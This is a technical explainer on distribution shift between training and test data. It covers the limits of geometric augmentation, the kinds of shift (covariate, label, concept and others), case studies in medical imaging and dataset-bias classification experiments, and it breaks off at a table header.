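# Distribution shift between training and test data beyond positional and geometric changes

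## What does geometric augmentation fix, and where does it stop?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is tested or used on. For example, an image classifier, which assigns labels such as "cat" or "pneumonia" to pictures, often becomes less accurate when the pictures come from a different camera, hospital or decade than its training pictures. One of the oldest and least demanding remedies is geometric augmentation, which adds shifted, flipped, rotated, cropped or rescaled copies of the training pictures. It works well against differences in where objects sit and how large they appear, but it doesn't address most other differences.

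### What a test score guarantees

The standard theory assumes that every example is drawn independently from a single probability distribution P(x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. Developers train a model on some of the examples and count its mistakes on the rest, the test set. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the open online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats this as estimating an average. The error rate on the test set estimates the error rate over the whole population, and the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test examples, so halving it takes four times as many. With about 2,500 examples, the estimate has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Being 95% confident that the estimate is within one point requires about 10,000 examples by the usual approximation, or about 15,000 for a guarantee that holds for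 finite samples.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) writes the guarantee as a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for m test examples,

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.4 percentage points. The proof requires the test examples to be independent of the training set. The "true error" is the error on the distribution that the test examples came from, so the bound does not apply to error on any other distribution.

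Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that when the training distribution p_S(x, y) differs from the later distribution p_T(x, y), no method can be guaranteed to work without some assumption about how the two are related. For example, if pictures of cats and dogs stayed the same but every correct label swapped, nobody could detect the change from the unlabelled pictures, let alone correct for it. Geometric augmentation assumes that the new images are moved, turned or resized versions of the kind already in the training set.

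### Positional bias

If every face in a dataset sits in the centre of the frame, the dataset has a positional bias, a regularity in where objects appear in the training images. A model can score perfectly on this data and on test photographs with the same framing without having processed a face near the edge. Size can be biased in the same way. Dive into Deep Learning describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the picture, because the training set had none.

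Ordinary photographs have this bias too, since people point the camera at what interests them. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) marked the eyes of the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the dog's face.

*Generalization to translation shifts* (Gunasekar, 2022) isolates the effect of the bias by changing only the position of the picture. For training, each 32-pixel-square picture from the CIFAR-10 dataset was placed in the middle of a plain 48-pixel-square frame. At test time the picture could sit at any of 289 positions in the frame, always complete and at the same scale. A standard convolutional network (a design that applies the same small filters across the whole image) scored 90.85% with the test pictures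 centred and 81.82% at the worst position. Other designs, which lack those shared filters, lost as much as 30 to 50%.

### How the copies work

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, set out the usual training procedure. The developer first chooses a set T of transformations, say all shifts of up to four pixels, and a rule for drawing from it at random. Training then repeats the following steps:

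1. Pick a small random batch of training images.
2. For each image x, draw a transformation t from T and compute the altered copy t(x).
3. Compare the model's output for t(x) with the original label y, and compute the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse.
4. Adjust the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same photograph comes round many times, usually in a different position. Over many rounds the procedure minimises an average over the copies as well as over the images:

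(1/n) Σᵢ [ average over t in T of L( f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) ]

Here f is the model, L is the loss and n is the number of training images. Suppose each example in the new setting is an example of the old kind transformed by a random t from T, with its label unchanged. Then this formula estimates the average loss in the new setting. Training on the copies amounts to training on the new distribution, and, as Gunasekar points out, no shift remains.

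The formula also shows the limit of augmentation, since it covers only the transformations in T. An image contributes least to it when the model labels every transformed copy correctly, which pushes the model towards invariance, meaning the same answer for every copy. If T contains rotations of up to 15 degrees, no term in the formula covers a rotation of 40 degrees, let alone a change of scanner. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) uses a related technique that averages a model's predictions over rotations between −θ and θ, and this too makes the model approximately invariant only within that range.

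Networks can do somewhat better than the formula requires. Gunasekar trained a variant of the convolutional network, with a different internal normalisation step, on mirror images of the pictures and random crops that shifted them by up to four pixels. This augmentation raised its accuracy over the 289 positions from a range of 87.97% to 91.48% to a range of 95.63% to 95.96%, even though the test pictures moved by up to eight pixels. Training on small shifts therefore made the network more robust to larger ones, but the test changed only position and held size and background fixed. When Azulay and Weiss also varied the size of the pictures, augmentation helped mainly within the range of transformations used in training.

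The invariance to small shifts that a network should learn from random crops depends on the image. In tests of mid-2010s networks trained this way, a one-pixel shift rarely changed the predicted label for pictures that resembled the training photographs. For unusual pictures, such as a dog at a distance among other objects, it changed the label close to 30% of the time.

Larger models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted the crop of each test photograph by one pixel, as a tiny turn of the camera would. DINOv2, a large vision model, assigned the same label after 97.6% of random shifts. Its internal representation was less stable. When they used it to find the most similar picture of the same class, the result stayed the same only 84.8% of the time. This matters because other systems often use the representation and ignore the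 label.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were still vulnerable to geometric changes in 2026. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine open models on 133 image alterations of varying type and severity. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by an average of 10.3 percentage points and mirroring it by 6.9, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. They recommend adding flips, resampling and elastic distortions to the training of such models. Part of the loss may not reflect model error, though, because mirroring an image changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left.

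### When the remedy applies

Geometric augmentation fixes a mismatch between training and test data if the developers know what the difference is and can imitate it with a transformation that doesn't change the correct label. For example, a team that doesn't know its cameras will hang from the ceiling has no reason to prepare for views from above. Even if the team knew, it couldn't create those views by rotating frontal photographs, because they don't show the top of the head.

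Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the task. An upside-down photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. The range of the transformation matters as much as its type, because a handwritten 6 tilted by ten degrees is still a 6.

Augmentation can hurt a model when the transformed copies fall outside the range of data it will encounter. Chen and colleagues prove that when transformed data have the same distribution as the originals, averaging over the copies reduces the variance of what the model learns, which is why augmentation can help even where no shift exists. When the two distributions match only roughly, the averaging also introduces a bias, which can outweigh the reduction in variance.

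Geometric augmentation tends to cause problems with medical images. *MNet-10*, a study of augmentation across several kinds of medical scan, notes that a clinic would almost never produce a flipped MRI scan, although researchers often report that flipping helps. *The Effectiveness of Image Augmentation in Deep Learning Networks for Detecting COVID-19* compared geometric transformations on three datasets and found that they harmed the model, which it attributed to the large number of distorted images. The transformations it illustrates include vertical flips and rotations of up to 90 degrees.

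*Automated Detection and Segmentation of Ascending Aorta Dilation* reports a more favourable result. The study altered chest CT scans only within the variation of routine practice, and the overlap between the model's outline of the aorta and the reference outline rose from 86.4% to 93.2%, where 100% is a perfect match. The alterations also included changes to brightness and contrast and added noise, so the gain cannot be attributed to geometric changes alone. The two results are compatible if plausible altered copies help and implausible ones hurt, but neither study tested that explanation directly.

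### What the copies leave in place

Even in everyday photographs, position is a small part of what varies. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained a standard network on ImageNet and got 63.49% accuracy without augmentation and 70.05% with the usual random crops and resizing. Random shifts alone achieved about 86% of that gain, reaching 69.14%. But the transformations that best accounted for the differences between pictures of the same class were mostly changes of appearance, such as colour and lighting, which standard augmentation often omits. The important transformations also varied from class to class.

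In medical imaging and many other fields, the biases that distinguish training data from test data are even more complex, and position is often the least important. Geometric augmentation does not solve this problem.

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have pneumonia, and the chest is always centred. A second hospital wants to use the detector, but its radiographers frame less carefully and the lungs often sit to one side. The developers add five shifted copies of each X-ray, which gives them 6,000 training images with lungs in many positions. After retraining, off-centre framing should cause few errors.

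Shifting an image moves its pixels without changing their values, so all 6,000 images still have the contrast of the first hospital's scanner. They also show the same 1,000 people, with the same ages and the same other illnesses. Pneumonia still appears in 30% of the images (1,800 of 6,000), whereas the figure at the second hospital might be 3%. Altering brightness and contrast can imitate another scanner to some extent, but changing existing X-rays can't add new patients to the training data.

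A project can fail because its training data lacks a group of people. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to donate blood for comparison. A classifier could easily have separated the two groups by differences unrelated to the disease, such as age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. Augmenting the students' samples would not have fixed this, because the altered copies would still not have represented healthy older men.

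Whether anyone notices such a problem depends on where the test cases come from. An internal test uses new cases from the same sources as the training data, while an external test uses cases from a source not used in training. Medical studies commonly report performance on both as an AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

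The AUC compares the scores of sick patients with those of healthy ones, so a change in how common the disease is does not by itself alter it. A scanner that raises every score by the same amount also leaves the AUC unchanged, but a fixed alarm threshold would then flag many more healthy people. A detector can therefore become much less useful while its AUC stays the same.

In the pneumonia example, an internal test would use X-rays from the first hospital, with the same scanner, patient population and 30% disease rate. The detector could score very well, and the score would be a correct estimate of its performance at that hospital. Measuring its performance at the second hospital would require X-rays from there with reliable diagnoses.

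## In what other ways can training and test data differ?

The second hospital in the pneumonia example may have a different scanner, different patients, fewer cases of pneumonia, and radiologists who use a different threshold for diagnosing it. These differences affect different parts of the joint distribution P(x, y). The part that changes determines how far the model's training still applies and whether the change can be detected without new diagnoses.

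### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory offers two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

In the first version, P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the second, P(y) is how common each class is and P(x | y) describes what members of that class look like. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GeSS*, a benchmark of distribution shifts in scientific data, define four types of shift by the factor that changes:

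- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(y | x) changes.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same.
- Conditional shift: P(x | y) changes and P(y) stays the same.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, created a covariate shift using US census records from California. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About 80% of the people in the training data were under 25, and about 80% of those in the test data were older. A well-tuned XGBoost model, a standard type that combines many decision trees, lost 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. None of the loss came from a change in P(y | x), so a covariate shift can reduce accuracy even when the relation between input and label stays the same. The model had few older people to learn from, and their incomes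 are probably harder to predict, since guessing "no" is usually right for people under 25.

Zou and colleagues take their example of concept shift from materials science, where models learn to predict a material's band gap, which governs how well it conducts electricity. The training labels come from a calculation that needs little computing power but tends to underestimate the gap. A more accurate calculation, which needs far more, gives the same material a different label. Because the input is identical, altering inputs could not prepare a model for the change.

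The pneumonia example involves a label shift if the disease looks the same at both hospitals but its frequency falls from 30% to 3%. Suppose an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this patient has pneumonia:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

P(y | x) is 56% at the first hospital and 8% at the second, even though nobody has redefined the disease, so the types of shift overlap. Label shift is distinct because the change in P(y | x) follows entirely from the class frequencies, and developers who know the new frequencies can correct for it.

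Conditional shift is common in particle physics. In one simulation, Zou and colleagues trained a model to detect a particular particle decay amid about 10 background collisions, then tested it amid 50 or 90. The decay left the same tracks in both cases, but there was far more clutter around them in the test data.

### Five causes in medical imaging

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, connect these definitions to scanners and patients by asking how each image and label came about. They add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which the scanner records imperfectly as the image X. They also ask whether the label Y is a cause or an effect of the image. A biopsy result for skin cancer counts as a cause because it reflects the disease that gave the lesion its appearance, and editing the photograph wouldn't change it. An outline that a doctor draws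 around a tumour is an effect because it depends on the image.

This gives five types of shift. Population shift is a change in P(Z), for example in age, sex or diet, for tasks where the label depends on the image. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), for tasks where the disease causes the appearance. Manifestation shift is a change in P(Z | Y), where the same disease affects the body differently. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), such as a new scanner or protocol. Annotation shift is a change in P(Y | X), which happens when two centres use different grading scales or trainees replace senior radiologists.

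Some types of shift are harder to handle than others. Castro and colleagues point out that under pure population shift a correct predictor stays correct, provided the training data covered the kinds of patients it will be used on. They see no clear solution for annotation or manifestation shift without strong assumptions about what changed.

Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, found all five types relevant to a single project. Their model, IAIA-BL, classifies the edge of a breast mass in a mammogram as smooth, indistinct or spiky, and uses the result to estimate whether the mass is cancerous. It was trained on 516 images from Duke University, expanded to 5,000 using random flips, rotations and crops. The team then tested it on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes cancer-detection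 software.

| Type of shift | Duke (internal test) | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17% of images from women aged 50 or under | 30% | 10% |
| Prevalence | 36 of 78 malignant | 27 of 103 malignant | 447 of 449 malignant |
| Acquisition | Mostly GE machines, some Hologic | All Hologic, with proprietary image processing | About half GE, the rest Hologic and Siemens |
| Annotation | One specialist labelled every edge | Several radiologists, during routine screening | Several radiologists, who recorded only "spiky" or "not spiky" |
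| Manifestation | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

The AUC for classifying edges fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory. At iCAD, the AUC was 0.70 and covered only spiky edges. The AUC for predicting cancer fell less, from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Two comparison models trained on the same augmented images also got worse at Emory, by 0.08 and 0.19. At iCAD, the AUC for cancer means little because only two of the masses were benign.

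Annotation shift probably explains part of the difference between the two tasks. Biopsies confirmed the cancer labels at all three sites, but edge labels depend on judgement, and radiologists often disagree on them. At Duke the same person labelled the training and test images, so the model only had to reproduce one specialist's habits. Some of its apparent errors at Emory may be disagreements between radiologists.

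The study can't show how much of the loss each of the five causes produced, because they all changed at once. The evidence for manifestation shift is especially indirect, because Moffett and colleagues inferred from the drop in performance that the small training set had missed some forms of the disease. They did find evidence against one other explanation, since IAIA-BL still based its decisions on the mass rather than the surrounding tissue at both new sites. However, the looser boxes that Emory's radiologists drew around the masses may have inflated its score on this measure.

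Such mixtures are normal because a single change in the world tends to affect several factors. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, then used in clinics with weaker scanners and patients in a different age range. Both the image quality and the prostates would differ. The model might even learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer, which is a type of shortcut explained in a later section. *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* (Kilim, Olar and colleagues, 2022) likewise attributes the mismatch between medical datasets to a combination of differences in human tissue, physicians' labelling and the physical settings of the imaging equipment.

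### Selection and time

In the iCAD data, 99.6% of the breast masses were cancers, a rate no clinic has. The rate came from how images were selected, not from a difference in patients. iCAD had prepared its data for cancer detection and had outlined almost no benign masses, and Moffett and colleagues could use only images with outlines.

The effect of such a rule depends on what information it uses. If it selects cases at random, the dataset is a fair sample. If selection depends only on the image, P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. In Castro and colleagues' skin cancer example, doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied lesions lacks the ordinary moles that a screening tool would mostly be given. If selection depends only on the label, the result is label shift. Developers often cause this themselves by training on extra copies of examples from rare classes.

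A selection rule that depends on both image and label is worse, because it can create an association that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and half of all scans are blurry, regardless of disease. A curator keeps every scan of a sick patient, because they are rare, but only the sharp scans of healthy patients. The dataset then contains 50 blurry scans, all from sick patients, so a patient with a blurry scan has a 100% chance of being sick in the dataset, compared with 10% in the population.

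Data can also change over time while the place and the rules stay the same. Liu and colleagues trained models on 2010 records to predict which New Yorkers had public health insurance and tested them on records from 2017. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Only 13% of the loss came from a change in P(y | x), and the rest came from a change in P(x), or who was in the data. This was the only naturally occurring shift they singled out in which P(x) accounted for most of the loss, but one state and one outcome aren't enough to show that shifts over time usually follow this pattern.

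### A retinal screening system in the clinic

*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* (Vasilev, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to detect 15 conditions from photographs of the retina. On the internal test, its AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00 for every condition. In a clinic, it classified 64.7% of 68 cases correctly (95% confidence interval 53% to 77%). About 21% of the internal test images were normal, compared with 51% of the clinic images.

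To see what this change in class frequencies does by itself, assume a simpler test that flags 90% of diseased retinas and clears 90% of normal ones. For every 1,000 images it would produce these results:

| | Internal mix | Clinic mix |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased / normal images | 790 / 210 | 490 / 510 |
| Correct alarms | 711 | 441 |
| False alarms | 21 | 51 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 97% | 90% |
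| Share of all-clears that are right | 71% | 90% |

The test has the same error rate on each class and 90% overall accuracy in both columns, but in the clinic its alarms are less likely to be correct and its all-clears more likely. The effect is much larger for rare diseases. If the pneumonia detector had the same 90% rates, the share of its alarms that were correct would fall from 79% at the first hospital to 22% at the second.

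Vasilev and colleagues estimate that the change in class frequencies could account for 8 to 12 points of their system's loss of accuracy, but their own figures make this doubtful. If only the class frequencies had changed (pure label shift), the system would have recognised normal images as reliably as before, yet the share it recognised fell from 93% to 57% (20 of 35). On the internal test it found 90% to 95% of the cases in every category, so a different mix of categories could hardly have changed the average. The mix could matter more if those internal figures were inflated, and there is good reason to think they were.

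The problem was leakage between the training and test sets. The developers had split the data by image rather than by patient, so photographs of the same person could end up in both sets. To measure the effect, they used near-duplicate photographs and matching blood vessel patterns to group images that seemed to belong to one person, then made a new split that kept each group on one side. The mean AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and the average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases found, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. Some leakage may remain because the matching was imperfect.

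The leaked test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so leakage isn't a distribution shift. But they weren't independent of the training images, which made the internal test score an unreliable measure of performance on new images. Part of the gap between the laboratory and the clinic therefore came from an inflated internal score rather than a drop in performance.

Vasilev and colleagues name two further causes. One is variation in image quality and possibly in cameras, although they write that the clinic used the same devices that supplied training images. The other is shortcuts. Cataracts blur the photograph, so the system may have detected the blur instead of the cataract itself. With 68 cases, only two of them glaucoma, the study can't show how much each cause contributed.

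### What unlabelled data can reveal

A hospital usually receives new images long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. From the images it can estimate P(x), so it can in principle detect any shift that changes P(x). Covariate shift does so by definition. Label shift usually does too, because P(x) is a mixture of the classes:

P(x) = Σ_y P(y) P(x | y)

If the classes look different, changing their proportions changes the distribution of inputs, P(x). A concept shift that doesn't change P(x), like the swapped cat and dog labels mentioned earlier, can't be detected from unlabelled data.

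Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested this on ten datasets with a monitor that receives only unlabelled inputs and flags apparent shifts. They simulated label shift by changing the class proportions. On seven datasets, the monitor distinguished shifted from unshifted batches with an AUC of at least 0.92. It did little better than chance on two others, records of bank marketing and of diabetes patients, because inputs from different classes are so similar there that changing the class proportions barely affects P(x).

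They simulated concept shift by reassigning the labels and leaving the inputs unchanged. On nine of the ten datasets, the monitor's AUC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift, while the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On the tenth, their sampling method slightly altered the inputs, and the monitor reacted to that change. Real concept shifts rarely leave the inputs unchanged. For instance, a new labelling policy may arrive together with a new scanner, and the monitor could then raise an alarm in response to the scanner rather than the policy. Whether the monitor detects a shift is also a poor guide to how much harm the shift does, since the label shifts that set it off barely changed accuracy.

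A visible shift can still go unnoticed if nobody checks for it. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated changes in patients' sex, ethnicity and other illnesses, and in image quality. Performance was considerably worse for patients with other illnesses and for lower-quality images, but hospitals may not routinely record these illnesses or image quality once a system is in use.

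### How often P(y | x) changes

The most direct evidence on how often P(y | x) changes comes from tabular data rather than images. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on census, taxi and traffic-accident data, training in one place or period and testing in another. For 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy dropped by more than eight points, they split the drop into a part due to P(x) and a part due to P(y | x). The part due to P(y | x) is how much worse the model does, on inputs common in both settings, when the outcomes come from the new setting. It made up more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs (their introduction gives 80%).

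The figure applies only to harmful shifts, since they left out pairs with smaller drops. It also covers every change in P(y | x), including those that a label shift produces. The method can't make a comparison where the two settings share no inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that a change in P(y | x) isn't well defined in that case, and proposes a substitute that researchers can estimate from real samples.

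Liu and colleagues suspect that missing information is the main reason P(y | x) moves so often in tables. If c is something that affects the outcome but that nobody recorded, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

and P(y | x) can change merely because c has become more or less common. Suppose that 60% of graduates who speak English well earn over $50,000, compared with 20% of those who don't, and that this holds everywhere. Where 90% of graduates speak it well, 56% of all graduates earn that much. Where only 30% do, the figure is 32%. A model that has no column for English would see the same graduates with different incomes.

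Something like this seems to have happened when the team moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico. Accuracy dropped by about ten points, and 89% of the loss came from a change in P(y | x). When they added a column for English proficiency from the census records, the drop shrank to about two points. The same column made no significant difference when they moved the model from California to South Dakota, so which missing information matters depends on where the model is used.

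Changes in P(y | x) also make internal tests less useful for choosing between models. In the experiment with younger and older Californians, accuracy on the original data accounted for 84% of the variation in accuracy on the new data, so the better models mostly stayed better. In the comparison between California and Puerto Rico, it accounted for 19%.

Later work supports the main finding, though not independently. In August 2025 the same team published an expanded version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues), with eight datasets, 172 pairs of settings and 45 methods. Changes in P(y | x) were still the most prevalent kind. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared XGBoost with TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained for tables, on nine datasets from this and another collection. Both were less accurate under concept shift than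 under covariate shift. However, the two types of shift were tested on different datasets, some of which may be harder, and the comparison doesn't measure how often each type occurs.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that P(y | x) changes less in vision, because a picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows a cat in any country. The conjecture is less convincing for medical images. Radiologists may draw on blood tests that don't appear in the scan, they disagree about the edges of breast masses, and a faint shadow on an X-ray is less likely to indicate pneumonia where pneumonia is rare.

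## Can the bias of a dataset be measured?

Measuring a change in P(y | x) requires labels from both settings, but comparing P(x) requires only images. Since 2011, computer vision researchers have done this by training a classifier to recognise which dataset an image comes from. If two datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance, so higher accuracy means that the datasets differ. It is harder to establish how they differ and whether the difference would make a model fail.

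### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced the test as a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets and trained a linear classifier on standard image descriptors, such as a small thumbnail or a summary of the image's edges. The best version identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

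Part of this result is unsurprising, since some collections focused on city streets and others on landscapes or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier still got 61% right, compared with 20% expected by chance. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

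The score has a precise meaning. For two collections sampled equally often, the highest accuracy that any classifier can achieve is

best accuracy = ½ + ½ D(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two distributions of images, and D is the total variation distance, the largest difference that any criterion can produce between the share of one collection that meets it and the share of the other. Suppose 70% of one collection and 20% of the other are outdoor photographs, and they differ in no other way. Then D is 0.5 and the best accuracy is 75%, which a classifier reaches by assigning every outdoor picture to the first collection and the rest to the second. A real classifier may miss some differences, so apart from sampling error its accuracy gives a lower bound on D. But a difference in file format counts toward D just as much as a difference in the objects pictured.

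The score is also relative to other datasets. Torralba and Efros point out that comparing a dataset with the visual world would require a sample of that world, which would be another dataset and could have its own biases.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Torralba and Efros also measured how much the differences affect performance on a task. They trained models to find pictures containing a car, each on one of six collections, and tested every model on all six. They scored the models by average precision, which is 100% when every picture with a car ranks above every picture without one. The mean was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The score fell from 96.9% to 26.7% for models trained on Caltech-101, but only from 35.2% to 32.6% for those trained on PASCAL VOC.

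These drops reflect both dataset bias and how hard each test set is. When the task was to find people, a model trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% on the other collections, because people are very easy to find in two of them. Comparing models on the same test set avoids this problem. On ImageNet's car pictures, the model trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, and models trained on the other five collections averaged 29.4%.

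Torralba and Efros suggest four causes of dataset bias. Collections favour certain kinds of scene (selection bias), photographers frame objects in habitual ways (capture bias), and labellers disagree about what counts as, say, a painting or a picture (label bias). The fourth, negative set bias, comes from a collection's examples of things that are not, say, cars. To test for it, they kept each collection's own cars but drew the other images from all six collections. Models trained on three of the collections lost 16% to 20% of their average precision in detecting cars, because they mistook unfamiliar objects for cars.

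They also measured how much a training example from one dataset is worth when testing on another. On the PASCAL test, a training car from LabelMe was worth 0.26 of one from PASCAL, so replacing one PASCAL car would take about four LabelMe cars. A follow-up, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012), built the differences between datasets into the model, with one set of weights common to all datasets and a separate bias vector for each.

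### Web-scale collections

Later collections hold millions or billions of images, and their creators hoped that greater variety would reduce bias. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from a crawl of the web). They trained a neural network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. A network with 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the main one, was right 72.4% of the time.

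People did much worse, averaging 45.4% accuracy. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning each classified 100 images, with no time limit and with labelled training images to browse.

In one of several controls, Liu and He tested what memorisation alone could achieve by drawing three random sets of images from YFCC and treating them as separate datasets. A network could memorise which training images belonged to which set, but it did no better than chance on new images, so memorisation can't explain the 84.7% accuracy.

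To test for low-level cues such as compression, they degraded the training and test images in the same way. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 78.1% with heavy blur, 75.1% with heavy noise and 68.4% with every image shrunk to 32×32 pixels.

Liu and He then reused the network's internal features to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for an untrained network and 76.7% for a standard method of learning features without labels. Learning to tell collections apart had therefore taught the network something about content. Liu and He concluded that it had learned more than low-level cues, but they left open what exactly it had learned.

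Geometric augmentation helped the network tell the collections apart. With 10,000 training images per collection, adding random crops raised accuracy from 43.2% to 66.1%. Crops make individual pictures harder to memorise but preserve the differences between collections, so the network learns those differences instead.

### Traces of image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute the conclusion about content. They treat each image as a pair (S, N), where S is the content (objects, scenes, actions and composition) and N is everything else, such as resolution and compression. A classifier trained for accuracy uses both, choosing the collection i with the highest p_i(s, n). Measuring bias in content would require the distribution of S alone,

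p_i(s) = ∫ p_i(s, n) dn

and a choice based only on that. Since nobody can observe N separately, high accuracy could come from either component.

They suspect that the main cause is the original size of the image. Networks usually receive images of one fixed size, in this case 224 pixels square. Enlarging a thumbnail and shrinking a large photograph leave different patterns in the pixels, so the resized image still shows roughly how large the original was. The three collections differ in original image size. DataComp dominates among images about 100 pixels across, while CC is more common at about 640.

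Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks that named the right collection for 84% to 87% of real images, then gave them computer-generated textures without any content. Of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 measuring 640 by 640 pixels, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. An even split would give each collection about 333. Original size clearly influences the networks' answers, but this test doesn't measure how much it contributes on real photographs, because a texture contains no objects that could point to a different collection.

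They also tried to weaken the traces by shrinking every image to 112 pixels and enlarging it again to 224. Accuracy dropped to between 68% and 72%. Resizing also removes fine detail of the scene, so weakening the traces may not account for the whole drop.

Another experiment isolated what resizing changes by shrinking each image to 224 pixels, enlarging it to its original size and taking the difference from the original. Networks trained only on these differences reached 88% to 89%, more than networks trained on the images themselves. This shows how informative the traces are, but it doesn't rule out that the networks also used image content, because the differences consist largely of fine detail lost in shrinking, including the edges of objects.

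### Does clustering isolate content?

To measure content without training a classifier on the names of the collections, Saleknia and Sabokrou used clustering:

1. Compute a representation of each image with DINOv2, the large vision model mentioned earlier.
2. Compress the representation to 20 numbers.
3. Divide the images into three clusters with k-means, which places three centres so as to minimise the total squared distance between each image and its nearest centre.
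4. Pair the clusters with the collections in the way that gives the most matches, and count the share of images that match.

Clustering matched 46.95% of the images to their collection. On CIFAR-10, where the groups are kinds of object such as cats and ships, the same procedure matched 81.8%. A linear classifier trained to name the collection from DINOv2's representations was right 66.9% of the time, and retraining part of DINOv2 as well raised this to 85.7%. Saleknia and Sabokrou call the clustering result near chance and conclude that the usual test greatly overstates bias in content.

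The figure is almost 14 points above chance, so "near chance" describes it loosely. Even a low figure wouldn't support the conclusion, because clustering finds the largest variations among images, and these may not be the ones that distinguish the collections. For example, two collections might each contain half indoor and half outdoor photographs, with dogs in 90% of the pictures in one collection and 10% in the other. If the setting affects the representation more than the dog does, two clusters will separate indoor from outdoor pictures and match the collections no better than chance. A classifier that looks for dogs, which are part of the pictures' content, will identify the right collection 90% of the time.

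Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten clusters, and the match was always weak. This makes it less likely that a few large, distinctive subgroups exist, but ten clusters are very few for web images, which vary in thousands of ways.

In one check, they enlarged DataComp images with a network that adds plausible detail, then tried to separate the enlarged images from the originals. Clustering scored 50.0%, exactly chance, while a linear classifier on the same representations scored 76.6%. They count the chance-level score in favour of clustering, since the images' content hadn't changed. But it also means that clustering can miss a difference that the representations contain, so it could also miss a modest difference in content.

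The choice of DINOv2 also matters because it is trained to give the same representation to different crops and recoloured versions of a picture. This makes it less sensitive to resizing traces, but also to framing and colour, which can affect how a model performs in a new setting. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that the representations only approximate content and may omit concepts that were rare in DINOv2's training data.

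Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) gathered more direct evidence in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* by converting images from the same three collections into simpler forms and training a new classifier on each.

| What the classifier received | Share of images assigned to the right collection |
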